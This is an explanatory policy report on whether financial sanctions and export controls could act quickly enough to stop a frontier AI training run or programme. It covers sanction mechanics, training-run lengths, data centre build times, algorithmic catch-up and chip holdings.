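# Whether financial sanctions act fast enough to stop a frontier AI training effort

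## What financial sanctions are and what they would have to stop

Financial sanctions are government measures that cut a target off from money or payment services. Governments use them to change or hamper the conduct of states, companies and individuals. Several proposals for an international halt on advanced AI would have members stop training AI above a set size and use sanctions against countries that stay outside and keep training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts such an agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. It names sanctions and visa bans as the standard forms of pressure, and reserves the outright disruption of a project for cases where pressure fails.

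Whether sanctions could work depends partly on speed. Suppose a company in a state that has not joined the coalition starts a training run, which is one continuous computation that produces a model from data. The run will take nine months on chips that the company already owns and keeps in its own country. At the end of month two, the coalition freezes the company's assets. By month nine, the company cannot use its accounts abroad, and some foreign lenders and suppliers have dropped it, but it still has the chips. The run will have stopped only if it needed something in those seven months that the company could no longer pay for, or if the company or its government decided that finishing was not worth the harm from the sanctions.

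### How financial sanctions reach their target

Financial sanctions rely mainly on banks to enforce them. In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes lists of sanctioned people and organisations, chiefly the Specially Designated Nationals List. OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026) describes how banks apply these lists. A bank runs software that compares its customers and payments with the lists, and staff check whether each match is correct. If it is, and the sanctions call for an asset freeze ("blocking", in American usage), the bank moves the funds into a separate interest-bearing account and reports to OFAC within ten business days. The target still owns the money but cannot withdraw, transfer or otherwise use it. A bank that lets a forbidden payment through may owe a civil penalty even if it did not know the payment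 was forbidden, so it has a reason to refuse doubtful payments too.

A freeze of this kind covers property that is in the United States or held by a US person. US persons include American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies incorporated in the United States, and those companies' foreign branches. The freeze also applies to any firm in which blocked persons together own 50 percent or more, even if OFAC has not listed that firm by name. It does not cover money that a developer keeps in a domestic bank in its own country. Other members of a coalition would have to freeze property in their own jurisdictions under their own laws.

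Exclusion from correspondent banking restricts payments rather than savings. To make payments in a foreign currency, a bank usually holds a correspondent account with a bank in the country that issues it. When a company outside the United States buys equipment in dollars, its bank tells the American correspondent to debit that account and pay the seller's bank. If the correspondent closes the account, the foreign bank can no longer use it to make dollar payments for any of its customers. It must find another bank willing to carry the payment or persuade the seller to accept another currency. Exclusion from payment messaging disrupts the instructions banks send each other. Most cross-border payment orders go through SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium. A bank without access to SWIFT keeps its money but must arrange each payment by slower and clumsier means. Both measures affect all of a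 bank's customers, and the AI developer may be one of the smaller ones.

Secondary sanctions are penalties on third parties that keep dealing with the target. A bank in a neutral country may have no legal duty to freeze a developer's account, but the United States can threaten to freeze the bank's American assets or close its correspondent accounts. The bank then has to weigh one client against its access to the dollar. OFAC notes that explicit secondary sanctions were once limited to a few programmes, such as the one on Iran, and have since become more common. Most of its programmes also allow it to sanction foreigners who give "material support" to a listed person. The threat works only on third parties with something to lose in the sanctioning country.

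An investment ban cuts off new capital. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), proposed in October 2026, would widen a programme that has restricted American investment in Chinese technology since 2 January 2025. The programme now bans investment in Chinese developers whose AI systems meet certain criteria for use or training computation, and only requires investors to notify the Treasury of some other AI deals. Under the proposal, Americans could not invest in a Chinese company that develops any AI system, as WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026) explains. The ban would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases, according to Wiseman and Tang (2026), in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*.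 It would also leave developers with the money they had already raised, so a developer that had funded its training run beforehand would not be affected until it next sought funds.

Governments often apply several of these measures at once. In October 2026 the United States sanctioned five Chinese companies linked to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury had convicted of stealing AI trade secrets. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) lists Ding's start-up, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and MiraclePlus, an incubator that had given the start-up seed money in return for a stake. According to OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), the sanctions on one MiraclePlus fund include a freeze on all property and a $10 million annual limit on loans from US financial institutions. They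 also bar foreign-exchange dealings and bank transfers under US jurisdiction, and forbid Americans to buy significant amounts of the fund's equity or debt.

### Export controls and the Entity List

Export controls restrict goods and technology rather than money, by requiring a licence to sell listed items abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, keeps the Entity List, which names organisations that sellers may not supply with controlled goods without a licence. BIS most often reviews applications for these licences with a presumption that it will refuse them.

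An Entity List company can keep its finances almost untouched, even though people often call it "sanctioned". BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016), in the version of November 2025, explain that the list does not in itself prohibit wire transfers to or from a listed company, or purchases from it. A bank breaks the export rules if it finances a shipment it knows to be illegal, but a listed developer may still hold dollars, borrow abroad and sell to American customers unless another measure forbids it. A listing also does not automatically bind a company's legally separate subsidiaries, whereas an OFAC freeze covers those in which blocked persons own half or more. BIS issued a rule in September 2025 to extend its controls to affiliates, then suspended it, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.

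Export controls can restrict access to rented computing as well as shipments of chips. A developer without enough chips of its own can rent computing from a data centre in another country, which was for a long time an obvious way around the rules. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule restricts the supply of chips to the data centre's operator but does not stop the customer's payment.

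The distinction between financial sanctions and export controls matters because much of what is known about technology companies under American pressure comes from export controls. A company's decline after losing its chip supplier is weak evidence of what an asset freeze would have done to it. Wider statistics have a similar problem. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Sanctions*, review a database of 1,547 sanction cases from 1950 to 2023 that separates financial sanctions from trade, travel, arms and military ones. Senders very often bundle several types, and since the early 1990s they have almost always coupled partial trade sanctions with other measures, so it is hard to isolate how much of the damage the financial sanctions did. Early and Cilizoglu (2020), in *Economic Sanctions in Flux*, add that most scholarly knowledge of sanctions rests on older cases, although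 policymakers now use financial sanctions more than trade sanctions.

### The parts of a frontier training effort

A frontier training effort is the whole programme behind a leading AI model, and the main training run is one stage of it. The effort begins with a compute stock, meaning the AI chips that a developer or country already holds and can power. It also needs electricity and cooling for those chips, and staff who can keep thousands of them working on one computation. Before the main run, researchers carry out many smaller experiments to choose the data, the model design and the training settings. The main run then performs a very large number of arithmetic operations, each called a FLOP, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of the run. Afterwards the developer trains the model further to follow instructions, reason through long problems and use software tools.

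To stop a training run, someone has to permanently prevent its chips from computing. Developers save copies of a partly trained model at intervals, so a company that loses power for a month can usually resume from the last copy, having lost only that month and a little work. Sanctions must also take effect before training ends, because a trained model is a set of files that its owner can duplicate, and later sanctions do not delete them.

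Stopping a programme means keeping the developer from preparing and carrying out later runs. A coalition could fail to stop the current run but still stop the programme, if the developer never acquires the larger compute stock that the next run would need. It could also stop the current run without stopping the programme. Scher and colleagues point out that AI advances through better algorithms as well as more chips, so the capability achievable with a given number of FLOP rises over time. A developer that has to abandon a run but keeps its researchers and chips may therefore reach the same capability later with less computation.

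### Three delays, and two ways to work

Three delays separate the start of a forbidden effort from any effect sanctions might have. The first, the detection and decision delay, runs from the start of the effort to the adoption of sanctions. It includes the time intelligence agencies or inspectors need to notice the effort and the time governments need to agree on a response. Reaching agreement can take a long time even when the facts are public. US prosecutors charged Ding in 2024, but the sanctions on Ding's start-up came in October 2026. Officials may also reach a decision and then not carry it out. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June 2026 that an interagency panel had approved adding the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek and more than a hundred other firms to the Entity List, but that the administration was holding back to avoid friction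 with Beijing.

The cost delay is the time between the adoption of sanctions and serious losses for the target. Even a freeze may not take full effect on the day it is adopted. EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026) reports that the United States allowed certain transactions to continue until 19 January 2027, three months after the listing, so the parties could wind down their dealings. A similar allowance in the nine-month example would keep some payments lawful until the end of month five.

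The compliance delay is the time between the adoption of sanctions and the point when the target gives way. It starts at the same moment as the cost delay, so adding the two together would double-count the overlap. The compliance delay may also never end. Felbermayr and colleagues describe how two disciplines have converged on this question, with political scientists accepting that sanctions do substantial economic harm and economists accepting that such harm does not always change policy.

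Which delay matters most depends on how the sanctions are supposed to work. Early and Cilizoglu define economic sanctions as policies that use economic cost and stigma either to compel the target to change its behaviour or to limit its ability to act. The first is coercion, where the target could continue but chooses to stop, and the second is denial, which takes away what it needs to continue. Export controls aim mainly at denial. An asset freeze can serve either purpose, since the owners may stop in order to get the money back, or may need it to buy an essential part for the data centre.

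The condition for success can be put as simple arithmetic. Let *T* be the length of the run, *D* the detection and decision delay, *C* the cost delay and *K* the compliance delay. Coercion stops the run only if

*D* + *K* < *T*.

With a nine-month run and a freeze at the end of month two, the target has to give way within seven months. For denial nobody has to give way, so *K* drops out and the condition becomes

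*D* + *C* < *T*,

but only certain losses count towards *C*. The target must run short of something without which the computation cannot proceed. A company might lose half its revenue and still finish, if it keeps its chips, power and engineers. Another might lose very little money and stop for want of a replacement part.

Coercion has one possible timing advantage because it can begin before sanctions do. A threat alone sometimes changes a target's behaviour, and Early and Cilizoglu observe that the targets easiest to compel never have sanctions imposed on them. A government that believes the threat may forbid the training run before it starts, so that none of the three delays arises.

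If the aim is to stop a programme rather than a single run, *T* is the time the developer needs to reach the capability the coalition wants to prevent, including the time to buy more chips, build data centres and carry out later runs. Sanctions could then have years to work instead of months. They could also have less time than the nine-month run allows, if the developer was already close to that capability when the coalition noticed.

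## Measurements of AI training: how long a run, a build-up and catching up take

The time available to sanctions depends on *T*, the length of the run or programme they have to stop. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that collects data on AI, measured how training times changed across 38 frontier language models released after 2020, each among the five largest by training computation at its release. Training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.3 to 1.5. In another sample, Epoch AI found that training time grew by a factor of 1.53 a year, the number of chips per run by 1.69 and hardware speed by 1.41.

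Longer runs give sanctions more time, but Epoch expects runs to stop getting longer because, past a certain length, a developer would do better to wait and start with newer methods and chips. It estimates this limit at 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. On current trends, frontier runs will reach it around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

Runs in 2026 seem to be well short of the limit. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a thread by a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, outsiders usually estimate that the largest ones take three to four months. From data published by OpenAI, gw also infers a gap of five to six months between two of the company's base models (models fresh from the main run, without further training). One was Spud, from about March 2026, and the other was probably the base of GPT-6.2 Astra. The gap is only a rough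 guide to the length of either run, since it may include preparation and work on the two models may have overlapped.

If four months is about right, a freeze at the end of month two in the earlier example would leave the coalition's sanctions two months to work instead of seven.

### Why very long runs do not pay

*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) first set out the model behind the 8.6-month limit. In it, a developer has a fixed budget and wants the best possible AI model by a certain date. Starting earlier gives the developer more time to train, but starting later lets it use better algorithms and buy chips that do more computation per dollar. The model assumes that the developer fixes its methods and buys its chips on the day the run begins.

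Epoch's current estimates are that algorithms improve threefold a year, in the sense that the same result takes a third of the computation, and that hardware delivers 1.35 times more computation per dollar each year. Together these give a continuous growth rate of

*g* = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40 per year.

A run of *L* years has to start *L* years before the deadline, with methods and chips that are worse than the deadline's by a factor of *e*<sup>−*gL*</sup>. The effective computation it achieves is therefore proportional to

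*L* · *e*<sup>−*gL*</sup>.

The derivative with respect to *L* is *e*<sup>−*gL*</sup>(1 − *gL*), which is zero when *L* = 1/*g*. The best length is then

*L* = 1/(ln 3 + ln 1.35) ≈ 0.715 years ≈ 8.6 months.

The wide interval around this figure chiefly reflects uncertainty about algorithms, which may improve by anything from two to six times a year.

By the same formula, a four-month run achieves about 80 percent of the effective computation of an 8.6-month run that ends on the same date, and a three-month run achieves about two thirds. A developer that expected sanctions could therefore shorten its run while losing only a modest amount of effective computation, provided it could buy enough chips and power to spend the same budget in less time.

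The limit depends on the assumptions. Sevilla and colleagues originally used a slower rate of algorithmic progress, taken from research on computer vision, and obtained 1.2 years. When they added growing budgets, the limit fell to 6.5 months, because a developer that waited would also have more money to spend. It rose to 10.2 months if the developer could spend that money on extra chips during the run. They do not expect the model to hold for rented chips, because a developer that needs only a small part of a cloud provider's capacity can wait until shortly before its deadline and then train briefly on a very large number of chips.

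Evidence also suggests that developers do not plan this way. In 2023, students mentored by Epoch researchers tested the model on data from 95 past runs. The average run used chips about two and a half years old, which roughly halved the computation per dollar. Longer runs also got more computation per dollar, even among the largest runs, so many developers could apparently have gained by training for longer. New generations of chips arrive every year or two, so a delay of a few months often brings no better hardware. The model also gives chips no value after a run ends, although the developer keeps them.

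These findings are strong evidence against the model as an account of how developers decide, but weaker evidence against the limit itself. The longest run in the students' data lasted six months, which is within every version of the limit they tested except one of 5.4 months. Developers that want to release a product quickly will also train for less time than the model recommends, so the recommended length can still serve as an upper bound. But the agreement with past data is weak support for the limit, since many other models would also predict runs of under nine months.

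A more serious problem here is that the 8.6-month limit assumes a race, in which a developer gains by waiting because others keep improving algorithms and chips. If most of the world stopped that work, a developer outside the agreement would gain less by waiting, and longer runs would become worthwhile. With no algorithmic progress and hardware still improving at 1.35 times a year, the formula gives a limit of 3.3 years. Such a developer might still hurry because it expected the coalition to act, but the reasoning behind the 8.6-month limit would no longer apply.

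### Further training on an existing model

A developer may be able to make a large advance without a new main run. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) distinguishes pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, from the reinforcement learning that follows, in which the model practises tasks and training reinforces what works.

The later stage can add a lot of capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. OpenAI released them eleven months apart, in May 2024 and April 2025. That interval includes much of the work of developing a new method, so a developer copying an established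 one would probably need less time.

Training after the main run can also substitute for a larger main run. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training computation than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on further training a smaller model.

Sanctions timed to interrupt a main training run may come too late, because the developer already has its base model or can download one. A coalition could still try to stop the reinforcement learning that follows, which also needs chips. Lorica reports a related concern at Anthropic, that a limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning and look for better training methods in the meantime.

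### How long it takes to build a data centre

A developer without enough powered chips has to build data centers before it can train. Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company statements to estimate how long data centers take to build in the United States. It records when construction starts, when the site first operates and when its power capacity reaches one gigawatt. Satellite images don't show servers being installed, so Epoch assumes by default that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, and later if cooling or power equipment is still missing. The dates are approximate because of this assumption and because permits and clear images appear only occasionally.

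GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (January 2026) reported that the sites Epoch tracked took from just over a year to about 3.6 years between the start of construction and operation. Epoch's summary *AI data centers*, updated in November 2026, reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses Epoch's data to put the fastest completed build at about four months and the fastest planned gigawatt site at 12 months. The four-month case is probably Colossus, the Memphis data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI finished in 122 days, according to BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). xAI had been told to expect 24 months. It saved time by fitting out a former factory, and it was building in a country where it could buy equipment freely. A developer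 under sanctions would probably take longer, unless it had already stockpiled transformers, cooling equipment and other parts.

Finke uses these figures to decide how much notice a member should have to give before leaving a halt agreement. In Finke's scenario, a country outside the treaty that was far behind has acquired enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and is starting to build the facilities. Finke recommends four months' notice so that members can resume training in time to stay ahead. Sanctions could no longer stop the country from buying the chips, since it already has them. If construction and the run take four months each, the coalition has eight months from the first visible building work until the run ends. If the country instead builds a gigawatt site, which takes a year, the coalition has about 16 months.

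A run just large enough to break the treaty could be much quicker than a frontier run. Scher and colleagues propose to forbid runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a limit that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 exceeded about fourfold. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. At 40 percent of that speed, a thousand of them would reach the limit in about a month. A developer could house a thousand chips in a small facility, and Finke warns that building times may shorten if the limit is low enough for a small facility to reach. The resulting model would be well behind the frontier and would not yet have the capability that the coalition most wants to prevent.

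### Catching up with a halted frontier

Developers with few chips are currently falling further behind the frontier. According to Epoch's *AI data centers*, the computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months. A halt agreement would stop the frontier from advancing. A non-member (a state outside the agreement, or a company in such a state) could then catch up with fewer chips than the members have, if it found ways to reach the same capability with less computation.

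Suppose the best model at the time of the halt took *F* FLOP to train, and the non-member can manage only *F*/*k*. If the computation needed for that capability falls threefold each year, then after *t* years it is *F*/3<sup>*t*</sup>. The non-member can train an equally capable model once 3<sup>*t*</sup> = *k*, which gives

*t* = ln *k* / ln 3.

A developer with a third of the necessary computation needs one year, one with a tenth needs about two, and one with a thirtieth needs about three. The training run takes additional time.

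Several estimates support a rate of algorithmic progress of about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three: Epoch's estimate that the computation needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a guess of fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and an analysis of open models by Gundlach and colleagues that found about threefold. However, Epoch's interval for the rate is wide, at two to six times a year, and the time needed to catch up depends heavily on the rate.

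| Computation the non-member can manage | Years to catch up if efficiency doubles each year | Triples | Grows sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third of what is needed (*k* = 3) | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| One tenth (*k* = 10) | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| One thirtieth (*k* = 30) | 4.9 | 3.1 | 1.9 |

When the gap is small, a non-member can also close it by training for longer. If a frontier run takes three to four months, a developer with a third of the chips could perform the same number of operations in nine to twelve months without better algorithms. A threefold shortage of chips therefore gives the coalition roughly a year in either case. With a tenfold shortage, training for longer would take two and a half years or more, so better algorithms would matter more.

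New chips would shorten all these times. If a non-member's computing capacity grew at the record rate for a single site, about 3.3 times a year, it would close a tenfold gap in one year instead of two. In this calculation, preventing it from buying new chips doubles the time the coalition has.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China halted, the next closest country would probably catch up in a couple of years. In the formula, two years corresponds to a country with about a ninth of the necessary computation. They add that nobody knows how long it would take to get from the current frontier to superintelligence, so the danger may not begin when another country reaches the halted frontier.

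The threefold rate reflects a world where thousands of researchers at many companies improve algorithms and learn from each other's publications and products. If the members stopped, a non-member would have to find most improvements with its own staff and smaller stock of chips for experiments. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research into AI algorithms as well as training, which would leave a non-member with fewer new ideas to copy.

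Progress could also slow for a technical reason. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, raises the possibility that many improvements appear or pay off only in larger training runs. A developer that could not increase its training computation would then miss them. The threefold rate comes from years in which training runs were growing quickly, so it may be too high for a non-member with a fixed number of chips.

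AI systems that do research could raise the rate instead. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied this at Anthropic with access to internal data. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. Outsiders can check this only in part because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

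Some of the acceleration seems to be the kind a non-member with few chips would need. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who attributes a very large part of the acceleration to more efficient use of computation. If algorithmic efficiency improved ninefold a year instead of threefold, every catch-up time would halve, because ninefold is twice the rate on a logarithmic scale. A tenfold gap would then close in about a year, and the longest useful run would shorten from 8.6 months to 4.8.

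OpenAI's data on pretraining loss, which its chief scientist published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), also suggest that threefold may be out of date. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate from these data that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The commenter gw offers a less dramatic explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and use computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. If that is right, part of the jump happened only once, and projecting it forward would be a mistake.

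It is also unclear how much of this speed-up a non-member would share. The non-member would need AI systems good enough to do research and enough chips to run them, on top of the chips for its experiments and main training run. Davidson takes the doubling at Anthropic as evidence that a shortage of computing power for experiments is not severely slowing research now, but thinks it could later. Such a shortage would probably slow most potential non-members sooner, because they have far fewer chips than Anthropic.

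### How much capability a few months can bring

A delay of some months before sanctions take effect matters more when AI capabilities are rising quickly. METR's best-known measure of capabilities is the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that a model completes with a given probability, usually one half. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of tasks, mostly in software, and does not mean that a model can work unattended for two hours.

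The horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR's (2026) account of its updated test suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours.

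At the current pace, the horizon of the best models roughly doubles during a four-month run and grows more than fivefold in 8.6 months. In the nine-month example, the run ends seven months after the freeze. The horizon would nearly quadruple in that time, whereas at the older pace it would have doubled.

The measured doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

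A doubling of the time horizon is harder to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI, so a rise from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Today's leading models are past that range, so this distortion matters less for recent growth. Models are also weaker where success depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful.

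The trend also follows the best model at each date, and the companies that built those models were adding chips and staff throughout. A non-member whose chip supply had stopped would probably improve more slowly. If it began well behind the halted frontier, even several doublings might bring it only to capabilities that members already had.

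## What a sanctioned developer must still buy

Financial sanctions threaten a developer that rents its chips much more than one that owns them. A developer that owns its data centre makes its largest payments before the main run starts, and after that pays mostly for electricity, wages and repairs. One that rents has paid for little in advance, and its supplier can end the run by switching off access.

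### From chips to rented computing

Chips are the largest expense. An Nvidia H100 cost about $30,000 in mid-2025, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A foreign asset freeze can stop payment for chips still on order, but it cannot take away chips already running in the developer's own country. Because chips take time to install, those that arrived shortly before the sanctions may still add computing power afterwards. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that the cloud company CoreWeave took about three months to install chips in early 2025 and only weeks by late that year.

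Developers also pay for buildings early, but they may not own them outright. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that outside investors own part of some data centres and that others are collateral for loans. A developer that missed a loan payment could lose its site to the lender. But if the site is in the developer's own country, the lender would need help from that country's courts, and a government that wants the training run to finish is unlikely to allow the seizure. Sanctions would hurt a data centre sooner if it were half-built, since it may still need imported equipment.

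Electricity usually comes from a domestic supplier that bills in local currency, so financial sanctions would hardly affect it unless the power stations burn imported fuel. A site with its own generators is more exposed. By the supplement's rough calculation, 10,000 advanced chips running on diesel need about one tanker lorry of fuel a day. A site with 100,000 chips would need ten a day and would shut down soon after deliveries stopped.

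Spare parts are the most likely physical weakness of a developer that owns its chips, because many of these parts come from abroad. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 H100s, of which 148 came from faulty chips and 72 from the chips' memory. At that rate, if each of those 220 faults destroyed a chip, about 9 percent of the chips would be lost in a year. The true loss is probably lower, since engineers can return some faulty chips to service.

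Even if 9 percent of chips failed each year, a developer with 100,000 chips would lose only about 2,200 of them in 90 days. It could keep that many in reserve for about $67 million, or let the run finish a day or so late. A broken cooling pump or network switch could disrupt the run more, because it can idle many working chips at once. Smuggled chips carry a further risk because Nvidia would not service large clusters of them, and outsiders do not know how well other engineers can repair them, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy.

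Engineers who live in the developer's country can take their wages in local currency, but leading developers also pay in shares. OpenAI's share-based pay came to more than $2.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026), a Chinese news article on figures OpenAI gave its shareholders. An investment ban could cut the value of such shares within days. An asset freeze would also oblige any Americans on the staff to leave, since US persons may not work for a blocked company. Replacing them would be hard if, as the supplement estimates, only hundreds or low thousands of people have the skills to improve AI algorithms. Their departure would harm the design of the next model more than a run already under way, which mainly needs people to keep it going.

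The developer has most of the training text on its disks before the main run begins. The reinforcement learning that follows needs practice tasks and ways to grade them, and a developer may buy some of these from contractors abroad. If it could no longer pay them, it would have to write the tasks with its own staff and models, which might delay it by weeks or months.

Sanctions would act fastest on computing rented abroad. A cloud provider in a coalition country would have to stop serving a blocked customer on the day of the freeze, unless the sanctions allowed time to wind down, as those on Linwei Ding's start-up did. The November 2026 export rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies works more slowly. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres that already provide such services above a threshold equivalent to about 760 H100s have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export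 restrictions". A three-month training run already under way could finish in that time.

Suppliers reacted much sooner than the rule required. Fifteen days after the rule took effect, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) relayed reports that Nvidia had told its manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries and that banks had paused loans for related projects. These reports concern new chips and new data centres, and do not show that anyone cut off a Chinese customer during a training run.

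### The cost of keeping a run going

An example shows how little an owner has to spend during a run. A developer uses 100,000 H100s at 40 percent of their speed of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds:

10<sup>5</sup> × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

Each chip has a rated power of 0.7 kW. Epoch AI puts the power draw of a whole AI data centre at roughly twice that of its chips, which makes 1.4 kW per H100. Over 2,160 hours the site uses

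100,000 × 1.4 kW × 2,160 h ≈ 300 GWh.

At $0.08 per kWh the electricity costs $24 million, less than 1 percent of the $3 billion that the chips cost.

Newer hardware needs less electricity for the same computation. Nvidia's B200, which was common in 2026, performs about 2.5 times as many operations as an H100 and has a rated power of about 1 kW, so a site needs about 2 kW for each one. Its price is less certain. Nanos and colleagues infer from trade statistics an average price of $350,000 to $450,000 for servers passing through Indonesia and Malaysia. If a server with eight B200s costs $400,000, each chip costs $50,000 including its share of the server. The table compares the original run with the same run on B200s and with a run ten times larger.

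| | 100,000 H100s | 40,000 B200s | 400,000 B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation in 90 days | 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
| Power needed | 140 MW | 80 MW | 800 MW |
| Electricity used | 300 GWh | 170 GWh | 1,700 GWh |
| Cost of electricity | $24 million | $14 million | $140 million |
| Cost of chips | $3 billion | $2 billion | $20 billion |

A developer that rents its chips pays far more during the run than one that owns them. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Combined with Epoch AI's estimates of the company's computing capacity, that implies a price of roughly $2 per H100 per hour. At that price, renting 100,000 H100s for the run would cost about $430 million, or $144 million a month, while an owner of the same chips would pay $8 million a month for electricity. The renter would also have to send payments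 across a border, where sanctions can stop them.

### Who holds the chips

Epoch AI measures compute stocks in H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by an H100's. By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 16 million were in operation. The table combines estimates for five American developers from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) with ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China.

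| User | H100-equivalents | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |
| All Chinese users | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

These figures count the chips a developer can use, but OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of theirs. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies own just over 5 percent, excluding smuggled chips and computing they rent abroad. Everyone else, including smaller American companies, owns less than a quarter.

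If the United States and China both joined a halt agreement, a non-member would therefore start with a small share of the world's chips. That could still be enough for a large run, since one percent of the chips sold by the end of 2025 is about 200,000 H100-equivalents, twice the number required in the worked example.

If China stayed outside, the effect of a foreign freeze would depend heavily on where China's chips are. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 460,000 H100-equivalents of legally imported chips, 452,000 of smuggled chips and 904,000 of Chinese-made chips, and that Chinese companies rent just over a million more abroad. The first three groups, about 1.8 million in total, are in China, where a foreign freeze can't reach them.

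The number of smuggled chips may be much higher than ChinaTalk's estimate. Nanos and colleagues say more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At 1.4 kW per H100, this would be over a million H100-equivalents, and newer chips would raise the total. Smuggling during 2026 may explain part of the difference, since ChinaTalk's estimate stops at the end of 2025.

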